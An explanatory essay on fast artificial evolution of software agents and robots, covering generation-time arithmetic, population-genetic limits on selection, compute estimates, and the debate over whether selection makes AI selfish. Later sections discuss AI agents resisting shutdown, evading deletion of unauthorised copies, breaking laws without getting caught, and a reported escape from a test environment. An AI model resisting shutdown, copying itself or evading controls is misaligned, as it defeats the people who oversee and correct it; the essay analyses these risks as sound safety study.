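# Fast artificial evolution of software agents, and the risks of putting evolved agents into robots

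## What artificial evolution is and why its speed worries people

In artificial evolution, a computer or machine makes many variants of a program or design, tests them, copies the more successful ones with small random changes, and then repeats the process with the copies. Each round is called a generation. Engineers use the method to look for designs that would be hard to work out by hand, and biologists use it to study evolution where they can record everything. It can produce agents, which are programs that take in information about their surroundings and act on it. Some of these agents exist only inside computers, while others control robots.

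A generation takes twenty to thirty years in humans and about twenty minutes in fast-growing bacteria, but in software it can take a fraction of a second. Because of this difference, some researchers since the late 1980s have expected artificial evolution to quickly produce capable agents with traits that nobody asked for. They worry about what such agents would do in control of machines, especially machines that can make more machines.

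### The conditions for evolution

Evolution by natural selection does not need living tissue. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observes that the many summaries written by biologists and philosophers since then list three or four conditions, with a common core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness (roughly, success in reproducing). For software it is useful to count four: copying, inheritance, variation and unequal success. Copying is listed separately because in a computer somebody or something has to carry it out, and much of the argument about danger depends on who controls it.

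All four conditions can easily be met in a computer, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Copying a data structure in memory serves as reproduction, and the copy inherits everything in the original. Random changes to some of its elements supply the variation, and any rule that lets some variants leave more copies than others supplies the unequal success. Reproduction could be even simpler for AI systems already installed in devices, since Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that it requires only the transfer of algorithms from an old device to a new one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that Lewontin's conditions would hold for a population of AI systems, so natural selection would act on them and only its strength would be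 in question.

Meeting the conditions guarantees change over the generations, but the change may be small and may not be an improvement.

### One generation, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk. The engineer writes a controller, the program that turns the robot's sensor readings into movements. Its behaviour depends on eight numbers, which set how far each leg swings and when. A computer fills in these numbers at random ten times, which gives ten different controllers to start from.

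1. Each controller drives the robot for twenty seconds, and the computer records the distance covered. Most of the ten fall over within a metre. The best two manage 3.1 and 2.6 metres.
2. The computer deletes the other eight.
3. It makes four copies of each survivor and adds a small random amount to one or two of the numbers in every copy.
4. The two parents and their eight altered copies form the next generation, and the computer tests all ten.

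Most of the copies will walk worse than their parents. According to an account of evolved electronic circuits in Times Higher Education, 99 per cent of mutations lower the score. But if one copy reaches 3.4 metres, it becomes a parent and passes on its numbers. After a few hundred rounds the robot may walk well, although nobody has worked out how it should move its legs.

How long each generation takes depends on where the controllers are tested. On a physical robot, ten trials of twenty seconds take 200 seconds, so 200 generations take about eleven hours, even if nobody has to pick the robot up between trials. A simulator that runs a hundred times faster than real time, with ten processors testing the ten controllers in parallel, finishes 200 generations in 40 seconds.

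The list of eight numbers is the controller's genotype, the inherited description. The working controller, with its particular gait, is the phenotype. Random changes alter the genotype, but the test measures only the phenotype. When bodies evolve too, the genotype describes the whole robot, so *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) splits reproduction into two steps. First, a computer produces a new genotype by altering one parent's or mixing two. Then a workshop with 3D printers and assembly arms has to build the robot that the genotype describes, which is the hard step.

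The distance score in the example is a fitness function, the score a designer uses to decide which variants to copy. Nothing else in the process reflects what the designer wants. The score does not measure noise, motor wear or people standing in the way, so evolution leaves them to chance unless they affect how far the robot gets.

Most of today's AI systems, including large language models, learn by gradients instead. The training program measures a single network's error, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter that error, and shifts all the parameters together to reduce it. Each calculation gives a separate correction for every parameter, of which there may be billions, whereas an evolutionary test gives one score per variant. Where gradients are available, they usually make far better use of computing time. But they require an error that varies smoothly with the parameters,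 while evolution needs only some way to tell better from worse. Evolution can therefore alter things that have no gradient, such as the number of a robot's legs or the text of a program. It can also run without a designer's score if the variants copy themselves. Both methods can produce unwanted behaviour, since a network trained by gradients can also exploit a badly chosen score.

### Breeders and ecosystems

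Like a horse breeder, the engineer with the walking robot decides which candidates reproduce. In other experiments, researchers set no target. They release digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that compete for memory or processor time, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. Tierra and Avida, two closed software worlds from the 1990s, work this way.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, extend this contrast to AI in general in their 2026 article *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They discuss evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control copying, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls copying.

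In the laboratory, a walking controller leaves descendants only by walking far. If controllers could copy themselves from robot to robot over a network, a variant that walked no better but resisted deletion would leave more copies than its rivals, and in time most robots would carry it. Resistance to deletion would then be a selfish trait, one that spreads because it helps its carrier get copied, whatever it does to people. Both cases involve selection, so Boudry, a critic of the article, argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

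Breeding has its own weakness, however, because people can judge a very complex system only by its phenotype, meaning how it behaves under test, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026, *Reply to Boudry*). The boundary between breeding and the ecosystem scenario is also hard to locate in practice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators will struggle to apply it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. How close present systems are to the ecosystem scenario is still disputed.

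### The argument in five claims

People who warn about evolved agents often present their case as a single story. It contains at least five separate claims.

1. Generations in software are fast. de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe hardware meant to run 200 to 600 generations in about a second, or a few thousandths of a second for each. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the evolvable-AI article from the institute where Szathmáry is a professor, adds a second source of speed. AI systems could pass on what they had learned, and could improve their successors by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

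2. Many generations yield capable agents. The main precedent is life on Earth, where evolution produced the human mind. *The Ecosystem Path to General AI* (2021) proposes to repeat the feat with simulated ecosystems in which populations of agents evolve against one another. The simulator behind the proposal reproduced some population dynamics and behaviour known from real ecosystems, which is a long way from general intelligence.

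3. Selection yields traits nobody asked for. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprises in digital evolution, among them cases in which the fitness function rewarded something other than what its designer had in mind. They chose these from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection establishes that such surprises happen in many laboratories but gives no rate. For ecosystem scenarios Müller and colleagues make a stronger claim, that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

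4. A robot body turns those traits into physical harm. Eiben and colleagues argue that an evolved robot would not need human-level intelligence for this, because a machine with an animal's intelligence and a strong enough body could do serious damage. Their examples are imagined ones: robots that cut up car tyres because they need rubber, or pull down houses for the stone.

5. Copying or poor oversight makes the harm large. One badly behaved robot is an accident. Eiben and colleagues compare a population of robots that reproduces without control to a plague of locusts, in which no single insect is much of a threat and the swarm strips the fields.

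Fast evolution, capable agents, unwanted traits, physical harm and wide spread can each occur without the others. A search can run through a million generations in an hour and still stall at a poor design, while evolution on Earth produced capable animals very slowly. A laboratory that breeds controllers slowly can still produce a trait it did not want, and that trait may be harmless. An ordinary programming error can make a factory robot injure someone with no evolution involved. In the autumn of 1988, a program that did not evolve spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and brought computing at many American universities and national laboratories to a standstill.

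The warning of catastrophe holds only if all five claims are true at once, but much less has to be true for one person to be injured. The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Mathematics can partly answer how much evolution can achieve in a given number of generations. Evolutionary theory and software experiments help show which traits selection produces. Only tests with physical robots can show what difference a body makes, and the best evidence on copying and oversight comes from the record of deployed machines and self-spreading programs.

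### Where the warning came from

People compared machines with evolving species before the computer existed. The historian George Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, The Origins of [Artificial] Life*, discusses the comparison and takes his title from an essay that Samuel Butler wrote in 1863. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which coined the word "robot", the robots are close to extinction near the end. Eiben and colleagues quote the advice that Alquist, a human character, gives them: "If you desire to live, you must breed like animals."

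Seventy years later the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin turned the idea into a forecast (Farmer and Belin, 1990). Writing in *Artificial Life*, they expected organisms designed by humans, able to reproduce and evolve, to appear within fifty to a hundred years. They thought change would be extremely rapid because it would be partly Lamarckian, with improvements acquired in one generation passing directly to the next through deliberate redesign. Their worst case was self-reproducing war machines, which they wrote might become impossible to dismantle once in place, even if everyone agreed to do it. They estimated that computing power was growing a thousandfold every twenty years, but they saw an obstacle in software. Small random changes broke ordinary programs, and nobody knew when software would become robust enough to evolve freely. They did not want the work to stop.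 They thought artificial life might turn out to be humanity's most beautiful creation, and they called for people to shape it early.

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis held both attitudes in a more extreme form. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in 1989, he predicted "artilects", artificial intellects far beyond the human level, which would run "Darwinian experiments" on themselves and keep the successful results. He argued that people could not follow such changes and so could never be sure that the machines would stay friendly. He also argued that a built-in moral code would not protect people, because the random changes could alter the code as well.

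Through the 1990s de Garis led a group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, that set out to build artificial brains by evolution. Their machine used 72 reconfigurable chips. It was meant to evolve small neural networks called modules, each with up to 1,152 artificial neurons, and then link as many as 32,768 of them to control a life-sized robot kitten, Robokoneko. To produce one module, the machine would put a population of 30 to 100 candidates through 200 to 600 generations, which could require up to 60,000 tests. An earlier computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took up to 69 minutes to evolve a module, and the new machine was meant to do it in about a second.

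These were design figures, written in December 1998 before the machine existed, but modules had already been evolved in software simulations. In one simulation, a population of 15 took about 20 generations to produce a circuit for "exclusive or" (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) that scored 240 out of 256. In another, a module learned to tell a moving line from random noise, and de Garis and colleagues admitted that "we have no idea how the circuit does what it does". They considered this a strength of the method, because evolution could produce designs that engineers could not understand.

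The speed of one second per module applied only where electronics could do the scoring. Evolving the robot kitten's movements on its real body would be "hopelessly slow", the group wrote, because each test would have to wait for legs and motors to move, so they planned to evolve the motion modules in a simulator.

Even so, de Garis (2001) admits in *The Artilect War* that he is terrified of where brain building might lead, but carries on out of something like religious awe. That approach did not produce the success he feared. According to the Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, a fan-written page and a weak source, ATR received its machine in 1999, and de Garis, who had moved to the Belgian laboratory Starlab, had not produced a working brain by the time Starlab went bankrupt.

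## How much ability more generations can buy: mathematical limits

A short calculation settles the first of the five claims, that generations in software are fast. The second, that many generations produce capable agents, is harder to check. Since the 1950s, population geneticists have studied how much selection can achieve in one generation, and much of their work also applies to software.

### How long a generation takes

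Four quantities set the generation time:

generation time = (number of variants × length of one test) ÷ (simulator speed × number of tests run in parallel)

Simulator speed is a multiple of real time, so it equals 1 for a physical robot.

Suppose an engineer tests a generation of 1,000 walking controllers for 60 seconds each. Testing them one at a time on a single robot takes 60,000 seconds, or 16.7 hours. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time finishes one test in 0.06 seconds, and 1,000 copies running in parallel finish the whole generation in the same time. A thousand generations then take about 694 days on the robot and one minute in the simulators.

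The formula leaves out the time for sorting scores and making copies and, on a real robot, for recharging and repairs. Once every variant has its own processor, adding more allows a larger population but cannot shorten the generation, because the events within a test have to happen in order. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, tested up to 1,048,576 variants of a language model per generation, while a well-known 2017 experiment used at most 1,440. A simulator can speed up a test only if it can simulate what the score depends on. If the score depends on how people react to a robot, or on how its motors wear over a month, the test has to run in real time.

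The two routes in the example run the same million tests. If the simulator is accurate, both routes produce equally good controllers, but simulation produces them much sooner. How good the controllers are depends on how much each generation improves them.

### What one round of selection adds

Animal breeders predict the result of selection with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

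The selection differential is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. Heritability is the share of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

If the controllers walk 2.0 metres on average and the chosen parents walk 3.0, the selection differential is 1.0 metre. With a heritability of 0.4, the response is 0.4 metres, so the next generation averages 2.4. The other 0.6 metres of the parents' advantage came from luck, or from gene combinations that reproduction broke up. If the floor were so slippery that distance depended on luck alone, heritability would be zero, and selection would not increase the average distance over any number of generations.

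Multiplying the first generation's gain by the number of generations overestimates the total gain, because selection uses up the variation it depends on. Barton and Paixao (2013), in *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?*, calculate the limit for a trait that depends on a very large number of genes with small, separate effects, assuming no new mutations. If the breeder keeps a fixed number of parents in every generation, the total gain is about twice that number times the first generation's gain. With 30 parents, the limit is roughly 60 times the first generation's gain, however long the breeder continues. The model is crude, but in selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies, the gain over 50 generations was only 10 to 20 per cent below its prediction.

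Barton and Paixao also ask how best to divide a fixed number of tests between variants and generations. They find that the greatest possible gain grows with the square root of the number of variants tested. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the tests, and running a million times more tests can increase it at most a thousandfold. For a million tests with a constant population, the best plan is about 1,200 variants per generation for about 820 generations, close to the example above. In theory, that plan raises the average by 574 times the initial standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), but few traits can improve that much. If 10,000 genes with equal effects govern a trait and each starts with a 50 per cent chance of being the better version, the best possible design is only 100 standard deviations above the starting average.

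New mutations lift this ceiling, but since most of them do harm, they also pull the average down.

### Counting progress in bits

Another measure of progress is the information that selection adds to a population. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose that half of a large population of copied programs carries one version of a gene and the other half carries a worse version. Keeping the better half of the population supplies one bit, because it settles which version the descendants will have. Keeping the best eighth can settle three such questions at once. In general, keeping one variant in k supplies at most log₂ k bits. The engineer in the earlier example, who kept two controllers out of ten, gained at most 2.3 bits per generation. Over two hundred generations, that is at most 464 bits, or 58 bytes, about as much as a short sentence of text.

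Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit he first derived in 1995 on how much information a species can gain per generation. He counts only information that shows in the phenotype. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the spread of its body weights halves. For a species that averages N offspring per couple, Worden's ceiling is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which covers the brain, the immune system and everything else. If each couple had sixteen offspring and two survived, the ceiling would be three bits.

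The limit applies to the long-run average, so evolution can exceed it for a short time. For example, if moles stopped developing working eyes but kept the genes for them, their descendants could regain working eyes within a few generations, far faster than the limit allows for a new trait.

At one bit per generation, a thousand generations supply at most 125 bytes. A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 16 billion bits, and fixing all of them at that rate would take about 30 years, even if each generation lasted only 0.06 seconds. No useful network needs every bit fixed, so evolution would have to fix fewer than 16 billion, but nobody knows how many fewer.

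### When the limit loosens

The one-bit figure assumes that programs reproduce by plain copying, that the population is so large that chance plays no part, and that selection acts only by deciding which variants to keep. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result.

Copying is the most disputed. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which each genome is a string of G bits, each bit is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. When mutation was the only source of variation, the population gained about one bit per generation. With recombination, in which each child mixes the genomes of two parents, it gained on the order of √G bits per generation.

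For example, random genomes of 10,000 bits have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 40 good bits. If the survivors only copy themselves, the population loses much of its spread, so the next round of selection gains less. If they mix their genomes, their children vary almost as much as the original population did, and the next round can gain nearly as much as the first.

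Worden calls the model's central assumption, that the effects of genes simply add up, absurd for living things. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and a protein's shape depends on its whole sequence. He also objects that only a privileged observer could tell which bits are good. He concedes that his own proof was not rigorous, but holds that his limit also applies to species that reproduce sexually.

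Most of the independent evidence favours MacKay on recombination. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, a 2011 review by de Vladar and Barton, gives the same two results, one unit per generation without sex and a square root with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the strict version in his 2007 essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where he argued that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. A summary of the subsequent discussion on LessWrong reports that computer simulations did not support his argument.

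For software, the answer depends on how the genotype describes the agent. A program's source code resembles Worden's enzymes, because one wrong character can stop the program from running. Large neural networks can be much closer to MacKay's model. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of tasks, the effects of random changes to a very large network become approximately linear when the changes are small enough.

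Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit that accounts for chance in finite populations. The information gained per generation cannot exceed the population size times the "cost of selection", a measure of how much fitness varies (the limit doubles if both parents of each child are selected). Keeping the better half has a cost of one unit, so a population of 1,000 can gain at most 1,000 bits per generation. Evolution comes near this limit only when selection acts weakly on each gene, as it can when a trait depends on very many genes. If selection is so strong that a new gene takes over in a single generation, each unit of cost yields only one bit. Hledík and colleagues attribute the earlier, stricter limits to Kimura and Worden leaving chance out of their models. They also warn users of genetic algorithms that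 very strong selection brings quick gains but destroys the diversity on which later gains depend.

In living populations, selection must also protect past gains against copying errors. According to de Vladar and Barton, if the error rate per gene is one in a thousand, selection can maintain about 1,000 genes in a species that clones itself and up to a million in one that mixes its genes freely. Software largely avoids this problem because an engineer can save an unchanged copy of the best variant.

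The limit on keep-or-discard selection does not apply in the same way to methods that use every score. Evolution strategies test many random changes to a network's parameters, multiply each change by its score and move the parameters by the average of these products. If three of the changes score 2, 0 and −1 relative to the average, the first moves the parameters towards it, the second has no effect and the third moves them away from it. Bad variants therefore contribute to the update too, and the resulting network can differ from every variant tested.

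The information in the scores still limits such a method. In the system Sarkar and colleagues built, the processors exchange only the scores and reconstruct the random changes from shared seeds. If each of a million variants returned a 16-bit score, a generation could provide at most about two megabytes of information. The useful part is much smaller, because the scores are noisy and the information in them overlaps, but it can be far more than one bit.

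### Why a bit can be worth a lot or nothing

Worden imagines a fish evolving an organ that detects electric fields, which takes 40 bits of new design information. Suppose an artificial agent needs 40 yes-or-no settings for such a sense. If every correct setting improves the score a little, the simulators in the earlier example can find them one at a time, in about 40 generations or 2.4 seconds. If the score doesn't improve until all 40 are correct, evolution amounts to random guessing among about 1.1 trillion combinations. At 1,000 tests every 0.06 seconds, trying them all would take about two years, or two million years with 60 settings.

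Evolutionary biologists describe this difference using a fitness landscape, where each genotype is a place and its fitness is the height of the ground. Evolution climbs easily where the slope is steady, but has no consistent direction to follow where the ground is flat or broken. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) presents proofs that on some landscapes no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak, a genotype that no small change improves. The proofs assume, as is widely believed, that certain search problems have no fast solution. A smooth path to the top may exist on such a landscape but be far too long to follow.

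These are worst cases, and they do not show that walking, seeing or planning is among them. A population that never reaches a peak can still keep improving, and the paper argues that hard landscapes make open-ended evolution possible. Barton and Paixao see reason for some optimism about search in general, because a genome with many genes offers many directions in which to climb. They add that if real landscapes were so rugged that populations got trapped within a few steps, every other search method would fail on them too.

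### What it would cost to rerun natural evolution

Evolution looks quick to reproduce on a computer if we count only bits. Barton and Paixao cite an estimate by the geneticist Motoo Kimura that selection has accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period, which began more than 500 million years ago. A computer that gained one bit per generation, and ran each generation in 0.06 seconds, would accumulate as many bits in 69 days.

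But the tests would take far more computing. An animal's life is a much longer and richer test than a minute of simulated walking, and enormous numbers of animals were alive at once. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate the nervous systems of all those animals over a billion years. To finish within one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ in all. According to the Alignment Forum's *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, they concluded that computers would need more than a century of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years, to match evolution.

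Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI includes a similar figure, the "evolution anchor". Cotra assumed that the nervous systems of all animals alive at one time, most of them tiny worms, perform about 10²⁵ operations per second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, but outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at several times 10²⁶ operations. That size had been growing four- or fivefold a year, so 10²⁸ is a generous round figure for 2026. The evolution anchor is ten trillion times larger. If computing power doubled every two years, closing the gap would take about 86 years. If training runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, it would take about 20 years, but much of that growth has come from spending more money, and spending cannot keep multiplying for that long.

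Critics have argued both that such estimates are too high and that they are too low. They may be too low because they count only nervous systems, while bodies, weather, predators and food also shaped the outcome, and a simulation would have to include at least some of these. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. Anyone making the estimate must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so one success does not show how many attempts it usually takes. Shulman and Bostrom examined this objection at length, and how much it matters depends on how one reasons about this selection effect.

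These estimates may be too high because natural evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Most of its tests were on worms and insects, whereas a breeder could reward intelligence directly and end each test early. Language models have also acquired many human skills by learning from gradients and human writing, using around a ten-trillionth of the anchor's computation. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to when capable AI will arrive, but they do suggest that blind evolution from simple beginnings, at anything like nature's scale, is not feasible in 2026.

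### Skipping the blind search

People who worry about evolvable AI reply that it would not have to search blindly. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Luc Steels, one of the three researchers behind the concept, who calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an essay on an artificial-life website, similarly objects that Worden and MacKay leave out cultural inheritance and genetic engineering. Inheriting acquired traits, borrowing working parts and designing changes on purpose each get round a different obstacle.

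If a robot spends a day learning from its cameras and its successor starts with the trained network, the successor inherits far more information than the few bits that keep-or-discard selection could have supplied. The limit on information per generation does not apply, because the information comes from learning rather than selection. The learning still takes time and data, and a robot that learns only from rewards can gain no more information than the rewards contain.

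Copying code from another program is faster still. A program that copies a ten-megabyte vision module gains 80 million bits in one step. It also avoids the problem of the 40 settings that must all be right at once, since they arrive together and already work. But something had to produce the module first, and the module has to work with the rest of the new program.

Designed changes fail less often than random mutations. If 99 random mutations in 100 do harm, evolution tests about 100 variants for each one that does not. A designer that avoids harm half the time needs to test about two. It can also combine several changes that raise the score together, even if each alone would lower it. Engineers already use language models to propose such changes to programs. The knowledge behind a good proposal comes from the model's training, which somebody has already paid for. But on a very hard fitness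 landscape, a clever designer may do no better than evolution.

Worden's application of his limit to human evolution gives some support to the worry. He concludes that the human brain can have gained very little new design information in the past two million years, compared with what the mammalian brain already held. At less than one bit per generation, the gain over those roughly 80,000 generations would be under ten kilobytes. If Worden is right, that small addition to a brain that already worked well was enough to bring language and much of human intelligence. Agents evolved from today's AI systems would also start from something that works, so a tight limit on new information would not rule out large gains in ability.

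These shortcuts can reduce the number of tests but can't remove the need for them. If good design cut the candidates in the first example from 1,000 to ten, one physical robot could test a generation in ten minutes instead of 16.7 hours. Each test would still take a minute, and if the candidates also had different bodies, a workshop would have to build each one first.

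## Would selection make machines dangerous? The evolutionary arguments

Evolution could produce capable agents quickly without producing dangerous ones. The outcome depends on which traits help an agent to leave copies. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, makes this exact:

change in a trait's average = (covariance of the trait with the number of copies ÷ average number of copies) + average change during copying

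The covariance is positive if agents with the trait leave more copies than the rest, and negative if they leave fewer. Suppose half of a population of AI agents resist shutdown and copying is exact, so the last term is zero. If the resisters leave 1.2 copies each and the others 1.0, the resisters' share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one generation. With the same advantage, a trait that starts in 1 per cent of agents reaches 99 per cent in about 50 generations. But if the resisters leave only 0.8 copies each because customers avoid them, their share falls from 50 to 44.4 per cent in one generation and to below 1 per cent after 21 generations.

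The dispute is about whether harmful traits will help or hinder the spread of AI systems. Short generations speed up both outcomes.

### Does competition reward selfishness?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects selection to favor selfish agents. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, is selfish in this sense because it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. An AI system that takes people's jobs also counts as selfish, even if it has no idea what a person is.

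Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armies will largely decide which AI systems spread, whatever safety measures people intend, and that competition favours selfish systems. He imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law, and others telling them only not to get caught. The second group of agents has more options, so they generally do better and rivals adopt them. Similarly, a company can easily drop an agent that is simple to switch off, but will keep one that its daily work depends on. A few careful developers cannot prevent this, because less careful ones will outcompete them.

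Hendrycks sees signs of the process in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems learned from data, performed better and were much harder to understand. He also doubts that AI systems would evolve to cooperate with people the way vampire bats evolved to share blood with hungry members of their group. AI systems would benefit from returning favours only while people had something to offer, and selection for helping relatives would lead AI systems to help one another.

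In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. He bases his conclusion about selfishness on wild animals, which nobody bred. Dog breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and this has made many breeds gentle and obedient.

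Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he argues that developers who have to beat their rivals do not choose freely, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some critics had expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

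Competition can penalise unsafe companies, as it does in aviation, but conditions there are unusually favourable for this. A plane crash is public, it kills the airline's own customers, and investigators usually find the cause. A company whose AI agent quietly breaks the law may profit while the harm falls on strangers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulating AI may be harder than regulating reactors, which fail in a few well-understood ways. Neither side has measured whether selfish AI systems actually spread faster than others. Hendrycks relies on imagined scenarios and a few famous systems, while Boudry and Friederich rely on analogies with other industries.

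### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich use the idea of "Darwinian spaces", which Godfrey-Smith developed in a 2009 book, to explain why meeting Lewontin's conditions proves so little. Godfrey-Smith places each population on several scales instead of sorting processes into Darwinian and non-Darwinian ones. One scale measures how accurately offspring copy their parents. Others measure how smooth the fitness landscape is and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck.

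In populations that score well on these scales, selection can build complex adaptations step by step. Marginal cases have only some of the ingredients. For example, most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, and an empire can outgrow its neighbours without producing anything like offspring.

Boudry and Friederich place AI development among the less Darwinian cases, for these reasons:

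| | Typical animal population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely changes that engineers choose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From earlier versions and from competitors' systems |
| Selection | By the surroundings, with no plan | By developers, customers and regulators |

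They give most weight to the last row. When intelligent agents direct more of the selection, there is less reason to expect machines to have the instincts of wild animals.

The small number of competitors also supports them. If the market picks the best of ten rival models, that choice provides at most 3.3 bits of information, calculated as for the walking controllers. Even with several rounds a year, selection among so few models could not build an elaborate survival instinct from nothing. Almost everything in a new model comes from training and engineering. However, a few bits are enough to determine something simple, such as whether transparent or opaque systems dominate the market. The erosion of safety that Hendrycks describes consists largely of simple choices like this.

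A less Darwinian process can still be harmful, and borrowing and redesign can even make it faster. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. By their definition, AI weapons that an army breeds for lethality are domesticated, because people control which ones reproduce.

### Harm without high intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between controlled breeding and uncontrolled evolution, but think uncontrolled evolution may be close. They also expect evolving systems to be dangerous well before AI matches human intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has five genes and no brain but has evolved to manipulate mammals. It can make an infected animal aggressive, and the animal then spreads the virus by biting.

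Rabies shows that manipulation doesn't require intelligence, but it doesn't show that a new kind of replicator would soon become good at it. The virus's ancestors evolved inside animals for a very long time. A self-copying program that started from nothing would need its own long history of contact with people. One built on a language model would have a head start, because the model has already learned from human writing how people persuade one another.

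The Centre also argues that harm would require no special circumstances, because AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, and an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take what people need to survive. This argument assumes that nothing else stops the system's growth first. Bacteria that doubled every twenty minutes without limit would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but they run out of food long before that.

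People would try to stop the growth, but Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect limit on copying would select for AI systems that can get round it. In the same way, antibiotics kill most bacteria, but the resistant ones survive and multiply.

Stricter control of unauthorised copying can select more strongly for programs that evade it. Suppose network operators delete 99 per cent of a program's unauthorised copies every day, but only 98 per cent of a new variant's. The variant's copies are then twice as likely to survive each day. If the operators deleted only 50 per cent of ordinary copies and 49 per cent of the variant's, the variant's copies would be just 2 per cent more likely to survive.

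But strict control also shrinks the population. Suppose each program makes 50 copies a day and then stops running. If the operators delete 99 per cent of the copies, each program leaves half a surviving copy on average, and a population of 1,000 falls to about one in ten days. A variant that loses 98 per cent of its copies stays at the same number, while one that loses 97 per cent grows by half every day. The population escapes only if a variant that can grow appears before the rest die out. Imperfect control can therefore work if it acts early, while there are too few copies to produce many new variants.

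Medicine offers precedents for both outcomes. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, but no other human infectious disease has gone the same way.

### Can breeders control what they breed?

Boudry answered Müller and colleagues in an online essay and then in a shorter commentary for *PNAS*, which had published their article. *PNAS* printed their reply in July 2026, and Boudry responded online. Much of the exchange is about whether breeding AI resembles breeding animals.

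Müller and colleagues think the comparison is falsely reassuring. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk or the size of corn stalks, which don't affect whether people can control them. Developers, however, breed AI systems for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely through superior intelligence. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that these programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. In his view, a desire to survive or dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

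Chess programs show that a system can be highly skilled without any desire for power. They are weaker evidence about whether a skilled system can be controlled, because they can only choose moves. An agent that writes software and deals with people needs many of the same skills for its job as it would need to get around a restriction. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay points to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had bred them for a survival instinct.

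Some AI theorists argue that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent would resist shutdown even if it had not evolved to do so. Boudry finds this argument weak and speculative. If the theorists are right, limiting evolution would not remove the danger.

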